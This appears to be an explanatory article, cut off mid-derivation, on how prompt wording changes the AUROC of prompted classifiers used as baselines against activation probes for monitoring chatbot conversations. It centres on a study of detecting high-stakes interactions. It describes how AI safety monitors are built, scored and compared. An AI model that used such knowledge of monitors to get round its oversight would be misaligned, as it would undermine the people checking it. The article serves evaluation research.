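# How the choice of prompt template affects prompted classifier baselines, and how to choose templates fairly

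## Prompted classifiers, activation probes and the AUROC score

Text classification means sorting texts into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. A large language model can do this without being trained for the task. A developer gives the model a text along with a question about it, and reads the category from the model's answer. The fixed wording, with a slot for the text, is a *prompt template*. Researchers often use a model prompted this way as a *prompted baseline*, which they compare with their own method. In work on monitoring AI systems, that method is often an *activation probe*, a small classifier trained on the internal state of a language model. Researchers usually compare the two by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The prompted baseline's AUROC depends partly on how the question is phrased, so a different phrasing can change which method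 scores higher.

### From a text to a score

Suppose a company wants to flag high-stakes messages to its chatbot, meaning messages where a bad answer could do significant harm. One message reads: "Dad took his blood thinner twice today. Can it wait until morning?" The template puts the message first and then asks: "Is this situation high-stakes or low-stakes? Answer with one word, high or low." The developer inserts the message, runs the model on the resulting prompt and stops before it generates any text. The model has by then assigned a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. It might give "high" 0.60 and "low" 0.15. The remaining 0.25 is spread over all other tokens, including a capitalised "High", an opening such as "This" and the start of a refusal.

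"High" and "low" are the *label words*, the candidate answers whose probabilities the developer compares. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.51 and −1.90. The *log-odds score* is the log-probability of the positive answer, which stands for the class the developer wants to catch, minus that of the negative answer. Here it is 1.39. A score of zero means the two label words are equally likely, and a higher score means "high" is more likely relative to "low".

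Some studies work with a probability instead. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, gave each model two possible continuations, one judging the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and applied a softmax to the two log-likelihoods. They scored fixed continuations because models often refused to respond to the texts in their data. (When a continuation runs over several tokens, its log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens.) For two answers with log-probabilities a and b, the softmax is

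e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^a gives the right-hand side, which depends on a and b only through their difference, the log-odds score. The softmax rises whenever the log-odds score rises, so sorting messages by either one gives the same order. For the blood-thinner message, the softmax is 0.80, which is also 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15).

The raw probability of "high" can rank messages differently from the log-odds score. For example, a second message might get 0.30 for "high" and 0.01 for "low", with most of the probability going to other openings. Its raw probability is half that of the first message, but its log-odds score is 3.40, more than twice as large. Describing a baseline's score as "the probability of the positive answer" is therefore incomplete unless the paper also states whether the probabilities of the two label words were rescaled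 to sum to 1.

### What a probe is and what it costs

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.3-70B, the open model from Meta that McKenzie's team monitored, has 80 layers, and each list has 8,192 entries. To build a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, run the model over them, save the activations from one layer and fit a classifier to predict the labels. The classifier can be simple. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious prompts, one version is logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the user's message. The simplest probe that McKenzie and colleagues tried multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the text and converts the average to a number between 0 and 1. GPT-4o, another language model,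 generated their training texts and the labels used to filter them. The probe is therefore trained on labelled examples of the distinction it has to draw, while a prompted baseline has only the wording of its template.

A probe needs little extra computation when the chatbot is already answering the message, because it reuses the chatbot's activations and adds little more than a multiplication. McKenzie's team estimated 2 × 8,192 arithmetic operations per token for their preferred probe and roughly 16 billion for a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters, which is about a million times as many. A second run of the 70-billion-parameter model would take more than eight million times as many operations as the probe. These estimates leave out training and assume that the monitored model is already in use. Sorting an archive of old messages would require running the large model over every one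 of them first, which would remove most of the saving.

The layout of the template also affects how much computation a prompted classifier needs. McKenzie and colleagues say their prompted 70-billion-parameter baseline might have needed less if they had kept the conversation in its original format and put the question at the end, because the model could then have reused its earlier computation. They did not know how much this would affect its performance. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, built their prompted baseline by adding a question after the user's text. They list an ordinary probe as adding 0.1% to the monitored model's computation, and the largest of their separate classifiers as adding 25%. The probe figure is only illustrative, because the true one depends on confidential details of Anthropic's models.

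### AUROC, counted by hand

To turn scores into decisions, the developer sets a threshold and flags every example that scores above it. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of positive examples flagged, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of negative examples flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

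The area under that curve has a second meaning that is easier to work with. As Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, put it, AUROC is the probability that a score drawn from the positives is higher than a score drawn independently from the negatives. With ties counting half, a developer can compute it by going through all pairs of one positive and one negative example:

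AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs).

Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect separation gives 1. Here are six messages, with the blood-thinner message as P1 and its score rounded to 1.4:

| Message | True class | Log-odds score | Same score minus 2 | Answer at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | high-stakes | 1.4 | −0.6 | yes |
| P2 | high-stakes | 0.5 | −1.5 | yes |
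| P3 | high-stakes | −1.0 | −3.0 | no |
| N1 | low-stakes | 0.9 | −1.1 | yes |
| N2 | low-stakes | −1.0 | −3.0 | no |
| N3 | low-stakes | −3.0 | −5.0 | no |

Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. P1 scores above all three negatives, which gives 3 points. P2 scores below N1 but above the other two, which gives 2 points. P3 scores below N1, the same as N2 and above N3, which gives 1.5 points. The total is 6.5, so the AUROC is 6.5 / 9 = 0.72.

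The AUROC weights every pair of positive and negative examples equally, which is a drawback for some uses. A monitor that screens millions of harmless messages needs a very low FPR, but most of the area under the curve lies at higher FPRs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic FPR axis and measured the area only between 0.1% and 10%. Other studies report the TPR at a fixed FPR, often 1%, alongside the AUROC.

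### Adding a constant to every score

Suppose a new template makes the model less likely to answer "high", lowering every message's log-odds score by 2, as in the fourth column of the table. A pair's outcome depends only on which of its two scores is larger, and subtracting 2 from both doesn't change that. All nine outcomes stay the same, so AUROC is still 0.72. The same is true for any constant. More generally, Gneiting and Vogel note that strictly increasing transformations of the score do not change the ROC curve. The softmax is one such transformation, so probabilities and log-odds give the same AUROC.

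Unlike AUROC, accuracy can change when the scores shift. With the original scores and a threshold of zero, the classifier gets four of the six messages right. After the shift, it flags nothing and gets three right, no better than a rule that always answers "low".

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes a similar case. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. The oracles in the study often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test of detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which looks like guessing. But when the researchers ranked the examples by the difference between the oracle's "Yes" and "No" scores, the AUROC was 0.83. They also found that AUROC was markedly less sensitive than accuracy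 to the phrasing of the question, and they recommend it as the default metric for yes-or-no tasks.

A template can still change AUROC if it shifts the scores of some texts more than others. For example, a template that lowers the scores of long messages by 2 and leaves short ones unchanged can reverse the order of some pairs. In general, a template changes AUROC only if it changes how some positive example ranks against some negative one.

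### When the classifier gives only yes or no

Sometimes the developer has no log-probabilities, only the written answer. Each text then has one of two scores, yes or no, and many pairs tie. AUROC can still be computed, and it reduces to a short formula. A positive example gets a "yes" with probability TPR, and a negative example gets a "no" with probability 1 − FPR, so the positive wins outright with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The pair ties when both get "yes", with probability TPR × FPR, or when both get "no", with probability (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR). Adding the wins to half the ties gives

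AUROC = TPR(1 − FPR) + ½[TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves the same result in medical testing terms, showing that the AUROC of a binary predictor is the average of its sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR). This average equals the accuracy when the classes are equally common.

In the last column of the table, two of the three positives and one of the three negatives get a "yes", so the formula gives (1 + 2/3 − 1/3) / 2 = 0.67. The graded scores behind those answers gave 0.72. The yes-or-no answers don't show that P1 scored above N1. With the shifted scores, every answer is "no", so TPR and FPR are both zero and AUROC falls to 0.5. A constant shift can therefore greatly lower the AUROC of the written answers, even though it doesn't change the AUROC of the graded scores.

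Software packages can report different AUROCs for the same yes-or-no predictions because they treat ties differently. In Muschelli's example, a test flags 50 of 85 positives and 32 of 84 negatives. Most packages, including the widely used Python library scikit-learn, count ties as half and report 0.60. One command in the statistics program Stata gives ties no credit and reports 0.36. Muschelli also doubts that AUROC is the right way to compare a graded predictor with a yes-or-no one, since the latter has only a single point on the curve. It may be more appropriate to set the graded predictor at its best threshold and compare TPR and FPR, or accuracy. The same problem arises when a study compares a probe's graded score with a language model's written answers.

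### Choosing on one set of data, testing on another

Developers rarely know in advance which template will work best, so they try several. To choose fairly, they divide their labelled data into a *development split*, which they use to make choices, including the template, and a *test split*, which they use to estimate performance after every choice is final. *Test leakage* occurs whenever the test labels influence a choice that the test score is then used to evaluate.

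Say a developer has two templates and a probe. On the development split, template A has an AUROC of 0.86 and template B has 0.83, so the developer picks A. On the test split, A scores 0.82 and the probe scores 0.84, so the developer reports that the probe is slightly better. If the developer had instead run both templates on the test split, seen 0.82 for A and 0.85 for B, and picked B for that reason, they would have reported that the prompted model was better. B may really be the better template, but its 0.85 could be partly due to luck with those particular test messages, and choosing the template by its test score keeps any such luck in the result. The developer would need fresh messages to find out how much was luck, because the test split was already used to choose the template.

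Probes are open to the same mistake, since someone has to choose the layer and how to combine tokens. McKenzie and colleagues chose their main type of probe because it did best on the development data, and they kept it even though another type did slightly better on the test data.

Even with clean data splits, the meaning of "the probe beats the prompted model" depends on how the researchers chose the baseline's template. If they wrote only one, the result shows that the probe beat the model under that template, and another template might have reversed the result. The claim is stronger if they tried several templates on development data and used the best, as McKenzie's team did with four in their study of high-stakes conversations. It is then a claim about the model together with a certain amount of prompting effort, and readers need to know how much. No finite list of templates can establish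 that the model would have fallen short of the probe under every possible wording.

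## High-stakes conversations: four templates tried on six models

McKenzie and colleagues (LASR Labs, NeurIPS 2025) tested whether a probe could replace a prompted model for monitoring chatbot conversations. They wrote four templates and tried each one on six language models before running the final test. On the test data, a prompted model with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.01 AUROC higher than the probe built on it, while a prompted model with 8 billion parameters scored about 0.01 lower than its own probe. These gaps are small enough that the choice of template could decide which method scores higher.

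### The conversations and their labels

The researchers took their evaluation conversations from six existing datasets, drawing roughly 1,000 to 4,000 samples from each. GPT-4o then rated every sample from 1 (extremely low-stakes) to 10 (extremely high-stakes) and gave its confidence on a similar scale. Samples rated 1 to 3 became the negatives, and samples rated 8 to 10 became the positives. The researchers discarded everything in between, along with any rating GPT-4o was unsure of, and balanced the two classes. (They give the confidence cut-off for the evaluation data as 6 in one passage and 8 in another.)

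Four of the datasets have a development split and a test split. The test split was made second, by the same procedure, from samples not already drawn. Mental Health and Aya Redteaming have only a test split.

| Dataset | Contents | Average length in tokens | Development split | Reviewer agrees with GPT-4o | Two reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | chatbot conversations with harmful requests | 276 | yes | 88.6% | 80.0% |
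| ToolACE | synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 804 | yes | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| MT Samples | transcribed medical reports | 785 | yes | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| MTS Dialog | conversations between doctors and patients | 328 | yes | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Mental Health | social media posts, many about mental health | 170 | no | 92.3% | 84.6% |
| Aya Redteaming | prompts written to draw out harmful answers | 23 | no | 75.0% | 58.3% |

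The last two columns come from a check on GPT-4o's labels. The study's main contributors rated 20 samples from each dataset by hand, two people per sample. In a summary for the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that these reviewers agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time overall, but with each other only 77.6% of the time. GPT-4o's labels are therefore a reasonable stand-in for these reviewers' judgement. The labels are least reliable on Aya Redteaming, where many cases require knowledge of a particular culture, but with so few samples, the margin of error for that dataset is about 13 percentage points for agreement with GPT-4o and 21 for agreement between reviewers.

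Discarding the middle ratings makes the task easier for every method. The test contains no conversations that GPT-4o would rate 5, but a deployed monitor would have to score them. The AUROCs in this study therefore measure how well a method separates conversations that GPT-4o rated clearly high-stakes from those it rated clearly low-stakes.

GPT-4o also rated the probe's roughly 8,000 synthetic training texts under the same instructions, which were to use its prior knowledge and included no definition of "high-stakes". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the term. A prompted Llama or Gemma model has no GPT-4o ratings to learn from, and it loses points whenever its interpretation differs from GPT-4o's, even if a human reviewer would agree with it.

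### Four ways to ask the question

All four templates ask the model to judge whether a conversation is high-stakes or low-stakes. They differ mainly in where the question goes and what form the answer takes. The last column lists the models for which the researchers used each template in the final test.

| Template | Position of the question | Answer requested | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | before the conversation | "high-stakes" or "low-stakes", after a fixed opening phrase | Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B |
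| single-word | before the conversation | "high" or "low" | Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B |
| prompt-at-end | after the conversation | "high" or "low" | Gemma-3-1B |
| single-letter | before the conversation | "A" for high-stakes, "B" for low-stakes | none |

The Gemma models come from Google, and the number before the "B" gives a model's size in billions of parameters. The default, single-word and single-letter templates put the question in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message, so the model processes the question before the conversation. The prompt-at-end template puts the question after the whole conversation.

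The default and single-word templates begin with the same request and differ almost entirely in the answer format, so if one scores higher, the format is the likely reason. A difference between single-word and prompt-at-end is harder to interpret, because prompt-at-end moves the question, adds headings and replaces "analyze" with "classify". The researchers didn't need to know why one template beat another to choose a good baseline, but their results can't show how much the position of the question matters by itself.

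The four templates vary the format of the question, but none defines "high-stakes" or gives an example. This could matter for these datasets in particular. In ToolACE, the stakes can depend on where the system is deployed. Giving a stock price is routine in most settings but can be high-stakes when an agent supplies a trading firm with live data. The two datasets of harmful requests include psychological harm, hate speech and references specific to one culture. A template that told the model how to treat such cases might have done better than all four, or it might have moved the model's interpretation further from GPT-4o's.

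Scoring fixed continuations avoids refusals under all four templates, because even a model that would have refused assigns some probability to each answer. When the answers are longer, any opening words they share add the same amount to both log-likelihoods, so they don't affect the difference.

### Choosing a template for each model

The researchers ran all 24 combinations of four templates and six models on the development splits and averaged each combination's AUROC over the datasets. For each model, they then ran the template with the highest average on the test splits. Each model had one template for all datasets, so a template that did very well on medical reports and badly on tool use could average lower than one that was fairly good at both.

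The researchers chose the single-word template for the three largest models, default for the two smaller Llama models, and prompt-at-end for Gemma-3-1B. Every baseline would have scored lower on the data used to choose templates if they had written only the single-letter template. Writing only the single-word template would not have changed the scores of the three largest models, but it would have lowered those of the three smallest. Using that template for all models would therefore have been unfair to the small ones, because it would have made them look weaker relative to the large ones than they were.

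McKenzie and colleagues also plotted the average development AUROC under each template. They conclude that the choice of template can greatly affect prompted baselines, especially for smaller models.

That plot also shows a weakness in how the researchers applied their rule. They chose the templates using an earlier version of the datasets and did not choose again after the datasets changed, so some models went into the final test with a template that was no longer the best on the development data. Unlike test leakage, which can make a baseline look better than it is, an outdated choice will more often make it look worse. How much worse is uncertain, because the template that does best on the development data may not do best on the test data.

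Similarly, the probe used activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B because an earlier cross-validation experiment had favoured it, although layer 30 came out best in the published version. (Cross-validation means repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest.) Accuracy declined only slowly after layer 30, so the probe probably lost very little by using layer 31, while a small model could have lost more from the wrong template.

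The selection rule also affects how "untrained" the baseline is. The researchers did not change the prompted models' weights, but they chose the templates using labelled conversations from four of the six datasets. A company without its own labelled conversations would have to reuse a template that worked elsewhere. The results on Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, which make up a third of the average test score, are closer to that situation because the researchers did not use either dataset to choose the templates.

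### The probe against the prompted model

On the test data, the probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 for the same model prompted with the single-word template. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.887 and the prompted model scored 0.877. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that probes may be particularly valuable for smaller models, where prompting works less well.

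The comparison for Llama-3.1-8B is weak support for that idea. The probe's lead is 0.010, and small models are the ones whose scores depend most on the template. Llama-3.1-8B may also be one of the models with an outdated choice. If another template had raised its average by a little more than 0.010, the prompted model would have won for both sizes. The prompted model's 0.013 lead for Llama-3.3-70B is safer from this objection, since finding a better template could only widen it. (Whether a gap that small exceeds chance depends on the number of test conversations and on how the two sets of scores vary together.)

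The study's error bars show the standard deviation across three training runs with different random seeds, for each method that needed training. A prompted model has no training run to repeat, but its score can still change under another reasonable wording of the prompt, and the error bars don't measure that variation.

The researchers used development data to choose the probe as well as the prompt, with six candidates for the probe and four for the prompt. The six probes combined activations across tokens in different ways, including averaging them, taking the maximum and using only the last token. The researchers chose the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Another type scored slightly higher on the test data, and switching to it would have narrowed the prompted model's lead, but that would have been test leakage. The researchers also tuned each probe's training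 settings. They say they did not search exhaustively for probes or baselines, and that the rankings might shift with more tuning.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The probes performed roughly in line with the baselines on the four datasets with a development split. The methods differed most on the two datasets that the researchers did not use for development. On Aya Redteaming, the probes clearly beat every baseline except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but on Mental Health they did worse than nearly all of them. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that judgements on Aya Redteaming vary between language models, since both high-scoring methods relied on Llama-3.3-70B. They do not know why the probes did badly on Mental Health, though they found many false alarms on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?" With a different mix of datasets, either the probes or the baselines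 could have had the higher average.

The gap looks larger when false alarms have to be rare. McKenzie and colleagues report in their summary that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations and the prompted Llama-3.3-70B caught about 55%. That is a difference of 12 percentage points, compared with 0.013 in AUROC. However, the researchers had picked the templates by AUROC, and the template with the best AUROC may not be the best at this strict threshold. A developer who plans to run a monitor at a 1% false positive rate would do better to choose the template at that rate too.

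The probe overtook the prompted models after further training on labelled examples from the target setting. Training on 32 such examples raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and training on 256 raised it above 0.97. The researchers report that this was higher than every baseline. They did not give their fine-tuned baselines (smaller models trained on the synthetic texts) the same further training, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of monitor gains more from new examples. For the prompted models, they used labelled data only to choose among the four templates.

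### Asking the model to reason first

The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, telling each model to write out its reasoning inside scratchpad tags and then classify the conversation. The two right-hand columns below compare the results with those of the ordinary prompted baselines. The two middle columns repeat the comparison with the probes and add the missing result for the Gemma-3-27B probe.

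| Model | Probe | Prompted, as compared with the probe | Prompted, as compared with chain of thought | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | – | 0.766 | 0.544 |
| Gemma-3-1B | – | – | 0.713 | 0.597 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | – | 0.908 | 0.959 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | – | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.970 | 0.928 |

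Gemma-3-12B gained 0.051 from chain of thought, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.042. Llama-3.3-70B is the best of the six models when they answer directly but third with chain of thought, and Gemma-3-12B rises from fourth to first. A researcher who tried only one approach would recommend a different model as a monitor depending on which approach they tried.

The smallest models often failed to follow the instructions. Llama-3.2-1B gave invalid responses 77.3% of the time and Gemma-3-1B 35.3% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B's chain-of-thought AUROC was 0.544, close to guessing, but it reached 0.766 when the researchers compared the likelihoods of two fixed answers. Its low chain-of-thought score therefore reflects its trouble with the answer format more than its ability to tell the conversations apart.

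McKenzie and colleagues put less work into the chain-of-thought prompts than into the direct ones, and they name this as a likely reason why larger models did not do better with chain of thought. They also tested DeepSeek V3, which scored 0.958, and Claude Sonnet 4.0, which scored 0.960, but only with chain of thought. Since neither model went through the four-template selection, their scores are hard to compare with Llama-3.3-70B's 0.970. The researchers also consider chain of thought impractical for real-time monitoring, because the model has to generate its reasoning token by token before it gives a verdict.

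### Two averages for the same baseline

The table above gives two different scores for the same prompted models. Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.929 in the comparison with the probe and 0.970 in the comparison with chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.877 and 0.916 in the same comparisons. McKenzie and colleagues describe both sets of scores as averages over the six evaluation datasets, but they don't explain the difference in either place.

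The discrepancy is almost the same for both models, 0.041 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B. That suggests a common cause, such as a different version of the datasets, more than a typing error in one number. If there is a common cause, comparisons within each set of results would still be largely valid, but comparing a probe's score from one set with a prompted model's score from the other would be a mistake.

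Several of the study's conclusions depend on which average is correct. If Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.916 on the data that gave its probe 0.887, the prompted model beats its probe by 0.029, and the evidence that probes do better on small models disappears. The prompted Llama-3.3-70B's lead over its probe would grow from 0.013 to 0.054. The probe would also need more labelled examples to match the prompted model, because the 0.94 it reached with 32 examples is above 0.929 but well below 0.970.

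The comparison with newer models also depends on the baseline score, but in the opposite direction. The researchers say that DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 did not exceed their optimised Llama-3.3-70B baseline. That is true if the baseline scored 0.970, but both models are clearly ahead of it if it scored 0.929.

The best-supported comparison is between the probe's 0.916 and the prompted model's 0.929, because the researchers report both in the same set of results. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B has a small lead, which fits their statement that probes on this model needed examples from the target setting to overtake prompting. An OpenAI study had found some probes ahead of prompting without such examples, and McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their "extensively optimized" prompting baseline. Trying four templates for each model takes more effort than writing one, but "extensively"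 is a strong description of testing four undefined versions of the same question.

### Using the probe and the prompted model together

The researchers also tested combining the two methods in a cascade, in which the probe scores every conversation and a language model then scores the uncertain ones, those with probe scores closest to the median. For the uncertain conversations, they averaged the two scores, and for the rest they kept the probe's score. The cascade beat both the probe alone and the language model alone for most baselines, though not for the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which takes the most compute.

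The prompted Gemma-3-1B was an exception, because adding it to the probe made performance much worse than using the probe alone. Adding a fine-tuned version of the same model improved performance, even though that version alone was also weaker than the probe.

The choice of template can make a cascade perform worse even when it doesn't change the baseline's own AUROC. Adding a constant to every log-odds score doesn't affect AUROC if the same model scores every conversation. But a cascade ranks conversations with averaged scores alongside conversations that keep the probe's score, so a shift in the baseline's log-odds moves the first group relative to the second.

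Suppose a high-stakes message has a probe score of 0.50, which is near the median, so the cascade sends it to the language model. Under one template the language model gives it 0.80, and the average of the two scores is 0.65. A low-stakes message with a probe score of 0.60 is further from the median and keeps that score, so the cascade ranks the pair correctly. Suppose a second template lowers all of the language model's log-odds by 2. The 0.80 becomes 0.35 and the average drops to 0.43, so the cascade now ranks the high-stakes message below the low-stakes one, even though the language model alone has the same AUROC under both templates.

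McKenzie and colleagues found that most of their prompted baselines were poorly calibrated, meaning their scores did not match the actual share of high-stakes conversations. Poor calibration could help explain the result for Gemma-3-1B, although the model's weak ranking alone could also explain it. For a cascade, it is safer to run the whole system on the development data with each template and pick the one that gives the best combined result.

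## What in a template changes the scores

McKenzie's team found that templates mattered most for small models, but their four templates differed in several ways at once, so the experiment could not show which differences were responsible. Other researchers have changed one feature at a time, such as the punctuation or the label words. Most of them measured accuracy, which can change just because a template makes one answer more likely for every text. Splitting the score into parts helps show what their results imply for AUROC.

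### Three parts of a score

Write s_t(x) for the log-odds score of text x under template t. A researcher who has run several templates on the same texts can split every score into three parts:

s_t(x) = c_t + u(x) + e_t(x).

The signal u(x) is the text's average score over all the templates. The constant c_t is how much template t raises or lowers scores on average over all the texts. The interaction e_t(x) is the remainder, which depends on the template and the text together.

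For a positive text p and a negative text n, the difference in score is

s_t(p) − s_t(n) = [u(p) − u(n)] + [e_t(p) − e_t(n)].

The constant cancels in these differences, and AUROC depends only on their signs, so only the signal and the interaction can affect it. The signal is by definition the same under every template, so if a model's AUROC differs between two templates, the interaction must be the cause.

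A pair changes order only if the interaction is larger than the pair's difference in signal. Pairs with similar signals are the easiest to reverse, and a model that separates the classes poorly has many of them. This may be why the choice of template mattered more for McKenzie's small models. An interaction can also leave the order unchanged, as with a template that doubled every score, which would have an interaction term but the same AUROC.

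### Six messages under three templates

Suppose template A asks whether the stakes of a message are "serious" or "minor". Template B asks the same question but adds "If in doubt, answer serious", which raises every score by 1.5. Template C asks for "high" or "low" instead. Suppose also that the model tends to favour a label word that already occurs in the message.

| Message | True class | A | B | C |
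|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: "My chest has hurt since lunch." | high-stakes | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| P2: "I'm locked out and my insulin is inside." | high-stakes | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| P3: "My blood sugar is low and I feel faint." | high-stakes | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| N1: "Which high chair is easiest to clean?" | low-stakes | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| N2: "My sourdough has died. Please help!" | low-stakes | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
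| N3: "What rhymes with orange?" | low-stakes | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

Under template A, the positive message scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. The exception is P3 against N2. With a threshold of zero, the classifier gets five of the six messages right.

Template B's scores differ from template A's only by a constant. The high-chair message now scores above zero, so accuracy falls to four out of six, but the AUROC is still 0.89.

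Template C has the same average score as A, so the constant hasn't changed. But the word "low" in P3 lowers its score by 1.2, and the word "high" in N1 raises its score by 1.2. P3 now ranks below N1, AUROC falls to 0.78, and accuracy falls to three out of six. Subtracting 0.85 from every score under C would bring accuracy back to five out of six, the same as under A. AUROC would stay at 0.78, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change their order.

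### Punctuation, spacing and capital letters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested changes that should not affect a prompt's meaning. They varied spaces, line breaks, separators such as colons, capitalization and list numbering. All 53 tasks were multiple-choice or classification, and each prompt included one or five solved examples (few-shot prompting). The examples and their order stayed the same while the format changed.

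For each task, the researchers drew ten formats at random and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and a few tasks had gaps of more than 70 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not eliminate the gaps. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the gaps may be different sizes in current models.

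In their most extreme example of a single change, the model sorted passages into four types of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Random guessing among four categories would be right about a quarter of the time, so the colons did more than make the answers random. A model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage could score 4.3% if that category was rare. The colons may therefore have mainly added a constant to one answer's score, although accuracy alone can't confirm this.

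The format also affected comparisons between models. Sclar and colleagues compared Llama-2-13B with Llama-2-70B. In 14% of the cases where one model won by at least two points under one format, the other won by at least two points under a different format. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same template doesn't make a comparison fair. McKenzie's team avoided this problem by choosing a template for each model.

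A developer also could not count on reaching a good format through a series of small changes. When the researchers made two small changes in succession, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what a random ordering of the three accuracies would give.

### Correcting the constant

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had already explained much of this instability in GPT-3. They found that the model favoured answers that were frequent among the solved examples in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. With one pair of film reviews as examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 they tested was right 88.5% of the time. When they swapped the order of the two reviews, accuracy fell to 51.3%.

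They concluded that these biases typically cause "a simple shift" in the model's output. Under one prompt, GPT-3 classified far too many film reviews as positive at a probability threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%, so the model was already ranking the reviews well. With equally common classes, 94% accuracy at any threshold implies an AUROC of at least 0.88, because every positive review above the threshold outranks every negative review below it.

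Finding the best threshold normally takes labelled data. Zhao's team proposed contextual calibration, which estimates the shift without any. They replaced the text with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each answer. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, where 50% would have been neutral. For each real text, they then divided each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A" and chose the answer with the larger result.

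With two classes, this subtracts a constant from the log-odds score. Let p₊ and p₋ be the probabilities of the two answers for a text, and q₊ and q₋ the probabilities for "N/A". The calibrated score is

log[(p₊/q₊) / (p₋/q₋)] = log(p₊/p₋) − log(q₊/q₋).

The last term doesn't depend on the text. With the 61.8% above, it is log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, so every film review loses 0.48 from its score. Some reviews move from positive to negative, but none of them changes rank, and AUROC stays exactly the same. (With three or more classes, calibration can change the ranking of texts for one class, because it also reweights the other classes against one another.)

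With four solved examples, calibration raised the average accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%, and that of the largest from 93.6% to 94.3%. In a separate test with 15 formats for the same task, it raised average accuracy and reduced the variation between formats. Zhao and colleagues note that calibration does not eliminate the need to engineer prompts. One likely reason is that a constant can't correct the interaction.

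A content-free input can also give the wrong calibration constant. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were "N/A", the model was biased towards "entailment", apparently because the two strings match. Calibrating on that output could lower accuracy, though in a two-class task it would leave AUROC unchanged.

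Contextual calibration therefore does not help when comparing a prompted baseline with a probe by AUROC. It is useful for comparing them by accuracy at a fixed threshold, or when a cascade averages the model's scores with a probe's.

### Why the shift differs from one text to another

A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers at the last position, called a hidden state. The output layer then gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, by multiplying the hidden state by a list of weights for that token and adding up the products. The log-odds score is the difference between the logits of the two label words. For "high" and "low" it is

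s_t(x) = (w_high − w_low) · h_t(x),

where w_high and w_low are the two lists of weights and h_t(x) is the hidden state for text x under template t. A new template with the same label words changes the hidden state by some amount Δh(x), which changes the score by (w_high − w_low) · Δh(x). If that product is the same for every text, the template has only added a constant. If the product varies, there is an interaction.

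Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured the distance between a model's hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning. They tested 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They had expected a good classifier to bring equivalent inputs closer together, as an image classifier in their comparison did with pictures of the same class.

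From this distance they derived an approximate upper bound on how much the log-probability of the correct answer can differ between two prompts:

|Δ log π| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖.

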